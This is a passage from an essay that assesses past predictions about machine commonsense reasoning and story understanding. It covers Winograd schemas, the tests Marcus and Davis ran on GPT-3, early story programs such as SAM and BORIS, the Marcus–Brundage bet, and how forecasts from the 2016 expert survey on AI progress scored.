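RoBERTa, a similar model with more training, scored the 90.1% in November after it was also trained on WinoGrande, a much larger set of examples. To build WinoGrande, researchers paid people online to write roughly 44,000 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. They gave each writer a random topic to discourage repetition and had other workers check that people could answer the questions. The researchers then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection and discarded sentences that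 more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, since these probably contained giveaways. This left about 12,000 sentences.

Kocijan and colleagues found that word association could solve some sentences in the filtered collection, and that one sentence contained its own answer. That sentence explained that a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tablecloths "were square". Training on these flawed imitations still helped a model solve the carefully written originals.

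### Hofstadter's email and the organisers' verdict

Long before any program did well, several researchers doubted that success would mean much. Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis on 5 February 2011 to predict that the challenge would inspire "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. He liked Winograd's example but considered it one type among thousands, and he expected clever engineers to work on that narrow problem instead of the general one.

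Ed Hovy said in 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work out how to solve the Winograd schema test, and Kocijan later came close to doing so. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the organisers whether passing the test would convince them that a program was intelligent. Charles Ortiz was among those who suggested in 2013 that programs should also have to explain their answers.

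Kocijan and colleagues, who include Gary Marcus as well as Davis and Leora Morgenstern from the original team, concluded that these critics had been right. They wrote that the test was easy for people and easy to score, but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They thought it had been a mistake to assume that machines need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to just because people use it. They pointed out that models which chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice. The schemas also covered little of what people know. Only one required reasoning about one person's beliefs about another's beliefs, and hardly any concerned practical crafts such as knitting.

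Hofstadter was right that machines would pass the test without convincing the people who set it, but he was less accurate about how they would pass. The training on thousands of imitation schemas resembles the narrow engineering he expected, but GPT-3, which nobody had built for the schemas, scored nearly as well without that training.

### A wrong prediction or a bad test

In 2018 researchers found that 37 of the test's 273 sentences failed Levesque's condition about word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. Word association suggests that "it" is the roof, because people often repair roofs but not trees. These flaws cannot explain the high scores, because a system that got all 37 right by association and guessed the rest would score only about 57%.

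Yanai Elazar and colleagues made a more serious criticism in 2021. They argued that lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and overlap with training data had inflated the results, and scores dropped considerably when they corrected for these. But their analysis concerned systems trained on labelled pronoun problems, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge, and did not cover models trained only on text. OpenAI did find many of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, but the model scored only slightly lower on the others.

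So the judgement of difficulty failed as well as the test. In 2012 the organisers had correctly said that the challenge was far beyond existing technology, and they gave no date for success. But they expected hand-written knowledge to succeed and statistics to fail, and the reverse happened. They had judged statistical methods largely by counts of search results, which Kocijan and colleagues now call "much too simple a notion". Chomsky and Lenat had made the same kind of mistake when they judged all statistical methods by the simplest ones.

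They inferred that a machine must need explicit knowledge because people need knowledge. The labour of writing rules does not seem to have misled them, since they recommended writing knowledge by hand, as Lenat had done with Cyc, and can hardly have considered it hopeless.

There is some evidence that the organisers later changed their standard. In 2012 they wrote that a program which answered correctly would very probably be showing "behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". They agreed with Turing that behaviour mattered more than inner workings, and they wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". Ten years later, after programs had produced the behaviour, the organisers decided that it showed little.

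But the organisers had also written in 2012 that a program using statistics alone, without knowledge or anything like reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test. Critics had raised the same doubts before anyone knew the result, and the organisers admitted in print that they had expected too much from the test. The systems that passed were also making elementary mistakes elsewhere, which gave the organisers an independent reason for their verdict and a legitimate one for changing the test.

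Their proposed replacement was much vaguer. They doubted that any set of short questions of a single type could test commonsense, and suggested having a machine answer free-form questions about a long document or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely, but the proposal had no pass mark, so nobody can say whether this would count as success.

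### Grape juice and a dining table

Marcus and Davis collected the best-known examples of elementary mistakes. Marcus had earlier published questions that GPT-2 failed, and the forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 answered all of them well. One question was how many cookies there are in total if two plates hold one cookie each. The prompt told GPT-3 that it was the physicist Stephen Hawking and that it answered questions correctly.

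In August 2020 Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 with the help of a researcher who had access to it. They wrote the beginning of a story and let the model continue. They published every prompt and result in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020).

In one prompt given to GPT-3, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis commented that GPT-3 seemed to treat grape juice as a poison, although many recipes on the web combine the two juices.

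Another prompt described a dinner party for which you have to get a table through a doorway narrower than the table. GPT-3 suggested removing the door, then cutting it in half with a table saw and taking off the top half. A person would tip the table on its side or take off its legs. A table saw is built into a workbench, so it cannot cut a door that is still hanging. Given the same prompt with a different randomness setting, GPT-3 sensibly answered that you would have to take the table apart.

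In their magazine article *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis reported major problems in every area of reasoning they had tried. GPT-3 succeeded on 71 of the 157 tests, failed 70 and gave flawed answers on 16. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be hard and dropped those that a game based on GPT-3 had handled well.

GPT-3's answer to the grape juice prompt, "You are now dead", may reflect knowledge of stories more than a false belief about grapes. A story that mentions an accidental ingredient, a lost sense of smell and a great thirst sounds as though it will end badly. Defenders of GPT-3 pointed out that different wording often produced the right answer. This weakens the claim that the model lacked the knowledge, but supports the complaint that nobody could rely on the model to use it.

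Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting only the failures can show improvement but never decline. They ran 80 of their prompts again and counted 50% as successes, compared with 45% in 2020. The new version answered that the table should be turned sideways and that the grape juice would probably be fine. But when asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit there, two leave and three join, it answered five. The old version had correctly answered seven.

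They graded strictly, failing one answer about soup without a spoon only because it suggested a fork as a last resort. They also reported that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers, a difference the percentages don't show. By then, Winograd schemas were no longer a challenge. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) mentions that he was confident GPT-3 would do well on them, though it failed most of the other prompts he tried.

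Yann LeCun, who had built learned systems for decades, shared symbolic researchers' doubt that text could teach commonsense. He predicted in 2022 that a language model would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Current models handle both this example and the grape juice example easily.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often 18 recent models make odd mistakes, which collections of such mistakes cannot show. Their test has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four. Each group contains variations on one problem, such as naming the colours of particular letters in a sign. Each model answered every question six times.

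The researchers calculated two main scores. One is the ordinary share of correct answers. The other estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The score for the group is the product of this number for its four questions. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. It has answered 23 of 24 tries correctly, or 96%. But C(5, 4) is 5 and C(6, 4) is 15, so its score for the group is only one third.

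The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single tries right but averaged 86% on the stricter score. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter score. Giving it four tries at a question instead of one raised its success rate only to 97.9%, because it got nearly all the questions right every time and a few wrong almost every time. In the groups where leading models failed, they usually missed just one of the four questions, which fits Marcus's complaint about answers that change with the wording.

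Some of the remaining errors also resemble the shortcuts that Levesque tried to rule out. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either responded as if to a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise.

However, Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudging positions and directions in pictures or miscounting objects. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

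Other tests support this finding. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models all failed 62% of its counting questions in each of three runs. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which requires scanning a picture repeatedly, the best model of July 2026 solved 10.6% of the problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

*Humanity's First Exam* is harder for models than a typical set of easy questions, because its creators kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Only four of its 136 groups concern commonsense and physical reasoning, the subject of the old predictions. Still, the pattern of errors does not fit the reasons that symbolic researchers gave. They expected machines to fail because they lacked facts that people leave unsaid, but a model that counts seven mugs when there are eight is not missing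 a fact about mugs. Kocijan and colleagues came closer to describing these errors in 2022, when they wrote that AI stumbles over "basic concrete realities" more than over abstractions.

Whether the old predictions failed also depends on how often a machine has to succeed. Levesque asked for nearly human accuracy on a set of schemas, and machines reached that around 2020. Kocijan and colleagues had a stricter standard in mind when they mentioned self-driving cars, which need to be right almost every time. That standard is reasonable, because a machine that gets each step of a 50-step job right 98% of the time, independently of the other steps, will finish without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

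But a standard of never failing at anything easy would also exclude people. The volunteers in *Humanity's First Exam* worked with pen and paper and got 90.8% of the questions right, and the researchers attributed every wrong answer to the person rather than the question. Each volunteer saw only one question from any group of four, but if their mistakes were random, they would have got all four right about 68% of the time.

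## Predictions about understanding and writing stories

To follow a story, a reader has to work out what dozens of pronouns refer to, supply a great deal of unstated knowledge, and keep track of who wants what. Symbolic researchers were building programs to do this by the early 1970s. Researchers can mark a program's answers to questions about a plot right or wrong because readers largely agree on the answers. Story writing is harder to assess because readers agree much less about what makes fiction good. The predictions about writing also differ, with the boldest coming from philosophers and literary scholars, whose reasons had little to do with the labour of programming.

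### The robbery of Mr. Hug

John McCarthy, who had proposed the advice taker, later chose a New York Times crime report as a target for programs that understand language. *An Example for Natural Language Understanding and the AI Problems it Raises* (McCarthy, 1976) describes how three robbers took $1,200 from John J. Hug, a furniture salesman in Brooklyn, and were angry that it was not more. Two of them pushed him down a freight elevator shaft, and the third tried to crush him with the elevator car. Springs at the bottom stopped the car about a foot above him as he lay flat. A porter heard his cries about half an hour later. Hug went home from the hospital with a scraped left arm and an injured spine. Someone had slashed his right arm in another robbery about a year earlier.

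McCarthy listed 22 numbered questions that anyone who had understood the report should be able to answer. Four of them show the range:

| Question | McCarthy's answer | What a program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the money at the end? | The robbers | Robbers keep what they take |
| Did Mr. Hug want to be crushed? | No | People want to stay alive |
| Was his right arm slashed before his left arm was scratched? | Yes | The order of two events that the report tells in reverse |
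| What are the robbers' names and addresses? | The information is not available | A way to recognise what the report does not reveal |

Some answers are hard to get by logic even with all the necessary facts. A reader assumes that nobody except Hug and the robbers was in the store during the attack, but the story does not state this, and another sentence could add a fourth robber or a customer without contradicting anything. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so the reader's assumption cannot be an ordinary deduction. McCarthy proposed a rule of assuming no more people or things than the story requires. The rule also has to leave out people who must exist but whom readers don't consider, such as the police officers' mothers.

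McCarthy divided the work into four parts: translating English into a formal language, building up the facts of the story, writing down the general knowledge that the answers depend on, and deducing the answers. He called each part a difficult problem and wrote that AI was "not very close" to genuinely understanding such stories. Twenty years later he added that the memo's problems "haven't been solved or even substantially reformulated".

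This was an accurate judgement of the field in 1976, and it still was in 1996. It also fits the charge against symbolic researchers better than anything Lenat or Bar-Hillel wrote, because McCarthy measured the distance to the goal by four things that people would have to design and write. But he gave no date, and he did not claim that a machine could never learn to answer the questions. Language models now answer similar questions about news reports they have not seen, without translating the reports into logic. The Hug questions would be a poor test today because the memo has long been online with most of its answers, so a fair test would need a report of a new robbery.

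### Demons and scripts

Eugene Charniak, a graduate student at MIT, had already worked on simpler stories. In an example from *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (Charniak, 1972), Janet wants Jack's paints, looks at his picture and tells him that the paints make it look funny. The program has to explain why she said this. Charniak's model relates each sentence to knowledge about the world, and tries to generate and answer important questions of its own as it goes along. *Infants in Children Stories*, which applied the model to stories about babies, describes "base" routines, which contain general knowledge, and "demons", which contain expectations that come from the context.

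Marvin Minsky explains demons in *27.1 Demons*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, with a story in which Mary is thinking of giving Jack a kite for his birthday. Jane tells her that he already has one and will make her take it back. "It" has to mean the new kite, although Jane has just mentioned the old one. In Charniak's scheme, any hint that someone has bought a present activates a demon that checks for signs of the recipient rejecting it. If such a sign appears, the program looks for the present being returned, so "take it back" matches something it is already looking for. The difficulty is deciding which demons to activate and for how long, because too few will miss connections and too many will raise confusing false alarms.

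Roger Schank and Robert Abelson at Yale avoided some of this by storing expectations in bundles called scripts. A script lists what normally happens in a familiar situation. In a restaurant, a customer enters, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. In the mid-1970s Richard Cullingford built a program called SAM that used scripts in the following way:

1. It translated each sentence into a standard form, so that "John walked into Leone's" and "John came into Leone's from the subway" both became a person moving to the inside of a restaurant.
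2. It recognised this event as part of the restaurant script and loaded the script.
3. It matched the people and things in the story to the script's roles, such as the waiter, the cook and the meal.
4. It matched each later sentence to a step in the script and filled in the steps between. If John entered and then ordered lasagna, SAM added that he had seen a free table and sat down.
5. It answered questions, or wrote a summary, from the completed list of events.

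In SAM's longest story, John takes a bus to New York, a thief picks his pocket on the subway, and he eats lasagna at Leone's, finds he cannot pay, and has to wash dishes. SAM turned the story's nine sentences into a chain of 56 main events. Having no money violates one of the restaurant script's basic conditions, so the program checked earlier events, found the theft, and treated the missing money as a result of it rather than a new oddity. The processing took about eight minutes of computing time.

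SAM had three ordinary scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants, and each allowed only one main character. It followed a single line of events, so it could not represent a wine steward pouring the wine while the cook made the lasagna. The restaurant script alone contained about 64,000 characters of text, and it left out fast food. In *Plans*, Schank and Abelson admitted that they could not "begin to put in every possible script". They could imagine one for a driver being stopped for speeding, but concluded that people must also have more general ways of making and recognising plans.

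### BORIS and its two divorces

Dyer (1982), in *In-Depth Understanding*, uses a two-sentence story to show the limits of scripts. Willa is hungry. She picks up the Michelin Guide and gets into her car. No script covers hunger, guidebooks and driving together, but readers see at once that she is going to find a restaurant. PAM, a Yale program, made the connection by reasoning about goals: eating satisfies hunger, restaurants are one way to eat, the guide lists restaurants, and driving gets her there. Programs had to limit this kind of reasoning. An earlier one, MARGIE, drew every inference it could from each sentence, and the inferences multiplied so fast that it could hardly get beyond one sentence.

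Michael Dyer's own program, BORIS, combined 17 kinds of knowledge, including scripts, goals, emotions, friendships, favours and legal disputes. In its main story, Richard gets a letter about his old roommate Paul's divorce. Paul earns a small salary from the state school system and hopes that Richard, the only lawyer he knows, will do him a favour. On the way to lunch with Paul, Richard nearly runs over an old man. He is so upset that he has three drinks, and then he spills coffee on Paul. He drives Paul home to change, and they find Paul's wife with another man, which ruins her case.

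The story does not state who wrote the letter, that Richard is the lawyer, or what Paul does for a living. BORIS correctly inferred all three, answering that Paul was a teacher. It also inferred that Richard spilled the coffee because he was drunk. Few programs of the time could have done anything similar.

But BORIS had a vocabulary of about 300 words and 20 phrases, and Dyer had made little effort to add any beyond those its stories and answers used. He offered a second story, also about a divorce, as evidence that the program was general. He first wrote that BORIS needed no additional knowledge to read it, but two pages later he wrote that he had to add some knowledge and rules. BORIS had more than 100 kinds of demon, and reading this story generated over 1,000 active copies of them. Dyer did not connect the program to a news wire because it might be "quite some time" before a suitable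 story appeared.

Dyer also identified a deeper problem for programs that rely on expectations. The events that make a story memorable are often unusual ones that nobody can write into a script beforehand. BORIS handled some surprises by classifying them as kinds of failed plan that proverbs describe, such as closing the barn door after the horse has gone. This let hand-written knowledge cover more events, but a person still had to write down each kind of failure.

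These difficulties and years of writing rules did not lead the Yale group to predict that machines would never understand stories. The group added goals when scripts fell short, and then emotions and themes when goals fell short.

### From five sentences to a whole novel

In 2016 Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues published the Story Cloze Test, which resembles a very small version of the problem Charniak and Schank had worked on. A program reads four sentences of an everyday story and chooses between two endings. In one item, a student named Karen happily accepts her new roommate's invitation to a concert, and the show is thrilling. The program has to decide whether Karen then becomes good friends with her roommate or hates her. People got essentially every item right. The best program in the original study scored 58.5%, while guessing would score 50%.

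The test had a flaw like those in the collections of Winograd schemas. People had written the wrong endings in a slightly different style from the right ones, and in 2017 Roy Schwartz and colleagues showed that a program could use this difference to score 72.4% without using the stories. When their program also used the stories, it scored only 75.2%. A version of BERT reached 91.8% in 2019 after further training on the test's own examples. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 83.2% without any examples. It had never trained on labelled pairs of endings, so its score is less likely to come from a learned trick about their style.

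Following a novel means connecting events hundreds of pages apart. Marzena Karpinska and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 67 novels, most of them too recent to be in the models' training data. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. A model received the whole book and had to judge both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%, while human readers scored about 97%. Models did worse on claims that depended on the whole book than on claims that could be checked against a single sentence. In 2025 Sil Hamilton and colleagues asked seven leading models about the plots of novels, where the characters were, and how much time had passed. None remained reliable beyond 64,000 tokens, or roughly 48,000 words, which is shorter than most novels.

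Developers have greatly improved these models since the tests, so the results are a poor guide to what the best systems can do at the end of 2026. They are more useful as evidence of how the models failed. SAM failed because its programmers had not given it information about wine stewards. The newer models had plenty of information about people and situations. Their mistakes, such as the miscounted mugs, had little to do with missing knowledge and came from failing to keep track of details over a long text.

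### Programs that wrote stories by rule

James Meehan, also at Yale, finished a program called TALE-SPIN in 1976. It gave talking animals goals, such as finding food, and reported what they did to reach them. Meehan published its failures along with its successes. In one failure, a hungry bear asks a bird where to find honey, and the bird tells him about a beehive in an oak tree. The program had not been given the fact that beehives contain honey, so the bear threatens to hit the bird unless it tells him where to find honey. In the version produced after Meehan worked on this problem, the bear walks to the tree and eats the beehive.

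In another failed story, an ant falls into a river and gravity drowns. The program represented falling as gravity moving the ant into the water, which put gravity in the water too. The ant had a friend who could rescue him, but gravity drowned because it had no legs or wings to get out with and no friend to help. Each repair exposed another piece of knowledge that people never need to state, as the soup and bowl example did for pronoun rules.

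Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, and David Ferrucci, a computer scientist at IBM, got more polished results by giving up generality. Their program BRUTUS, which they described in a book in 2000, wrote short tales of betrayal on a university campus. In the best-known one, a professor promises to support a student's thesis and then betrays him at the examination. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written a logical definition of betrayal, plans for how such a plot unfolds, and patterns for literary-sounding sentences. They did not regard the program as creative, since they had supplied whatever creativity it seemed to have.

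Bringsjord and Ferrucci were experienced rule-writers who thought that machines could not match good human authors. They argued that to write a compelling story, an author must see events from inside a character's mind. This takes conscious experience, which they believed no computer could have. They also argued that people can tell interesting stories from uninteresting ones, but that no computer program could do so in every case. Neither reason was the labour of writing rules.

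Even if their argument from consciousness is right about machines, it supports their prediction about stories only if text written without experience always reads worse. A blind comparison can test this. Bringsjord suggested something close to one in 1998, when he proposed that a person and a machine each write a short story from the same opening sentence. Their claim about interesting stories has a similar gap, because a writer can produce some good stories without a procedure that correctly judges every possible story.

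### Fletcher's "logical proof"

Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, went much further in January 2021 with an article in the journal *Narrative* that offered a "logical proof" that computers would never read or write literature. He gave a popular version in Nautilus' *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Literature depends on narrative, and narrative consists of chains of cause and effect.
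2. Brains can think about causes because neurons pass signals in only one direction. A connection from neuron A to neuron Z is the thought that A causes Z.
3. The part of a computer that calculates, the arithmetic logic unit, can only combine the operations AND, OR and NOT. These are equations, and an equation means the same in both directions.
4. A computer can therefore represent correlations, such as that people who buy toothpaste also buy toothbrushes, but never causes, such as wanting clean teeth.
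5. So no computer can read or write literature.

Much of literature depends on cause and effect, though some poems hardly do. The claim about neurons is weaker. A brain could use a one-way connection to store the fact that night always follows day, but day does not cause night. A representation also doesn't have to run in the same direction as the events it represents. Readers understand "The vase broke because the cat jumped" even though it puts the effect first.

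Fletcher's account of computers is wrong. Signals in a logic circuit travel one way, from the inputs to the output. The AND operation is not reversible, because a false result does not reveal which of the inputs was false. A program can also store one-way links, and story programs had been doing so for over 40 years. SAM's record of John's trip marked the theft as the cause of the empty pocket. People had supplied the causal knowledge, but an ordinary computer stored and used it. Fletcher himself writes that computers dominate strategy games, and to play chess well a program has to work out what each move would lead to.

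Fletcher relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that correlations alone generally do not reveal causes. This limit applies to people as well as computers. Pearl also developed rules for calculating the effects of actions. Fletcher accepts that these rules work but claims they could never run on an arithmetic logic unit, because people have to perform some of the central steps. People usually do supply the assumptions about what can affect what, but computers can apply the rules once they have those assumptions. Pearl and Ilya Shpitser published algorithms for this in 2006.

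A computer can also simulate neurons that pass signals in one direction. Fletcher agrees that the brain is a machine, so he must explain why such a simulation would lack the brain's ability. He answers that neurons have functions that logic gates cannot reproduce. But this is close to the conclusion he set out to prove, and he gives no independent argument for it. According to *Can computers do narrative?* (2022), Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins published a response in the same journal a year later, and Fletcher replied in the same issue.

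Fletcher's article in Nautilus also flatly predicted that no computer would ever write a short story, however much fiction it received, and said that the best computers could produce was "word soups" with no coherent plot. These predictions have failed, since language models now write coherent short stories on request. GPT-3 was already continuing stories in readable, if not always sensible, prose months before the article appeared.

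Fletcher had not spent years writing rules for a story program, so that experience cannot explain his error. But he equated computing with symbolic logic, which he called the only kind of thinking computers can do. Logic gates carry out the arithmetic in a neural network, but they do not determine what the network's weights represent.

### Readers who did not know who the author was

In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked three leading chatbots and writers with graduate training in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. They showed pairs of passages to 159 readers, some of them expert writers, without saying who or what had written them. When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for choosing the AI passage on quality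 was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. The other readers had mixed preferences.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. This reversed the experts' judgement, and they now preferred the AI passages for quality (odds ratio 1.87) and especially for faithfulness to the author's style (odds ratio 8.16).

This is strong evidence against the idea that readers can always tell when a page of prose has no conscious author. It does not refute Bringsjord and Ferrucci's view of consciousness, since the machine could have learned from its training text how people describe experience without having any itself. The study also favoured imitation, because the AI could draw on an existing author's whole body of work and a 450-word passage needs no plot.

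Other studies found weaknesses that a single short passage would not reveal. Weijia Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models continue the same story openings many times. The same plot elements kept appearing across the continuations, but the models rarely reproduced the turns that human authors had chosen. A reader who saw only one continuation might think it original. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Kabir Ahuja and colleagues had models rewrite existing stories in a modern setting. An automatic check found plot holes more than twice as often in the new versions as in the originals.

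There is less evidence about longer work. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks predictions about mostly text-based games. By 2026 sellers were advertising visual novels, which are illustrated interactive stories, as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster's higher standard was a game made from a one-paragraph prompt that was decidedly better than an admired visual novel, or that offered ten hours of play as good as an admired text adventure. According to both AI models the forecaster consulted, no game had clearly met this standard. The check was very informal, and the standard reflects one person's taste.

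### The bet on films, novels and prizes

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a public bet on several of these questions. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident (20,000 / 22,000) that AI will succeed to consider the bet fair. Marcus only had to think the chance was lower than that, so the bet is weak evidence of how unlikely he thought success was.

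Four of the tasks concern stories:

- Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without giving away spoilers or inventing anything.
- Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives that go beyond the literal text.
- Write books of Pulitzer Prize standard, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
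- Write screenplays of Oscar standard, also with little or no human involvement.

The film task resembles a challenge Marcus set in 2014, to build a program that could watch any television show and explain, for example, why a character considered having someone killed. In 2025 he maintained that nobody had met it. By then YouTube let viewers ask Google's Gemini about the video they were watching, but the existence of this feature does not establish how often its answers are right.

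The remaining six tasks cover short biographies, legal briefs, new video games, long computer programs, the conversion of mathematical proofs into a computer-checkable form, and Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. Only the books, screenplays and discoveries must be of prize standard. An AI that did the other seven tasks would need just one of these three to reach eight, so Brundage could win with a discovery even if no machine had written a great novel.

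The bet is still open, and the judges may take months to decide after the deadline. Marcus later predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, but that figure is now nearly two years old. On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. Forecasters thus seem to have expected AI to understand novels within a few years, and other tasks to decide the bet.

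The reading tasks will be easier to judge than the writing tasks. Judges can check an answer about a character's motive against the book and count mistakes. They have no such measure for "Pulitzer-caliber," and Marcus and Brundage leave the decision to a panel with broad discretion. A judge who considers only the text could accept a machine's novel if experienced readers ranked it with recent winners, but one who thinks literature must come from someone's experience of life would reject it whatever its quality. To the second judge, no book could count as evidence against the claim that machines cannot write literature, so the claim would no longer be a prediction about what machines can do.

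## How machine-learning researchers' own forecasts scored

If writing rules by hand misled symbolic researchers about what machines could learn, researchers who worked on learned systems should have predicted the same skills better. In 2016, two years before the first large language models, hundreds of them answered fixed questions with dates and probabilities, so the results do not depend on which predictions people remember.

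### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Most worked in universities. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 years for a sample of those who did not reply.

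The questions covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each researcher considered four tasks picked at random, so between 24 and 52 people judged each task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years.

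The two halves gave different answers to what was logically the same question. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the first half's median forecast was an even chance of a machine-made US Top 40 song within ten years, while the second half's median was 27.5%. Grace (2017) counted 28 tasks that the median respondent expected machines to do within ten years under one way of asking, and 16 under the other. Two random halves of a group with settled views would not disagree that much, so many of the numbers were probably rough guesses.

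### How the Brier score works

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that machines will transcribe lectures by a certain year, a 50% chance that they will park cars and a 10% chance that they will mend shirts. The year comes, and machines can do the first two but not the third. The squared gaps are

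(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01,

and their average is 0.09. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

If the forecaster had swapped the probabilities for lectures and shirts, the gaps would have been 0.81, 0.25 and 0.81, averaging 0.62. The forecaster would still have expected one and a half of the three tasks to happen, but would have been wrong about which. Shuffling forecasts among tasks therefore helps separate knowledge of the overall pace of progress from knowledge of which tasks are easier.

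### Levermore's scoring

In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023) checked which of the 32 tasks AI systems had publicly done. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, so he compared the results with the researchers' probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that machines had done ten of the tasks, close to the nine or so implied by the researchers' medians.

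The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long (0.27) or to happen that much sooner (0.29). When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31. He concluded that the researchers had some idea of which areas would advance fastest.

Levermore's numbers support that conclusion only weakly. He shuffled the forecasts once, and the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who spread the researchers' expected total of nine successes evenly, giving every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers had predicted the number of successes well, but their views about individual tasks barely improved their score. Those views did contain some information, since machines had done four of the eight tasks that the researchers considered at least 50%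 likely, and six of the other 24. Levermore also lost some of the information in the forecasts by rounding most probabilities down to 10% or 50%.

Machines achieved six tasks that researchers had thought unlikely, and five of them involve language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python code, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining a program's moves in a game. The sixth was creating a video of a scene from a new angle. The four tasks that researchers had thought likely but that nobody had achieved were folding laundry and playing three kinds of video game (StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice).

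Changing the verdict on a single task can also shift the score. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then raised it to 0.21 after a reader persuaded him that ChatGPT could explain moves in games. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, he calculated that counting the high-school essay as a success would raise the score to 0.24, slightly worse than the even spread.

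### The record after ten years

Ten years after the survey, many more of its forecast dates have passed, but the two scorings of the full list are from 2023. The second is by Scott Alexander, the blogger who had retested GPT-3's failures. His *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the date of each achievement with the researchers' median date for a 50% chance of it. He found that the researchers' date was too early for six tasks and too late for six. Newer evidence on mathematics comes from the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra's *hurtling through 2026* and from Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

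The table's second column gives the median date by which the first half of the respondents saw an even chance of success, with the number of years from 2016 in brackets. The third gives the other half's median estimate of the chance of success by 2026.

| Task | Even chance by | Chance by 2026 | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 (4) | 90% | Not done by mid-2023 | Alexander |
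| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021–22 (5.5) | 55% | Not done by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2023 (7) | 25% | Done in 2023; at first disputed | Alexander |
| Write good Python code for simple procedures | 2026 (10) | 50% | Done in 2021; disputed | Alexander |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 (10) | 50% | Done in 2022 | Alexander |
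| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 (10) | 27.5% | Not done by February 2023 | Levermore |
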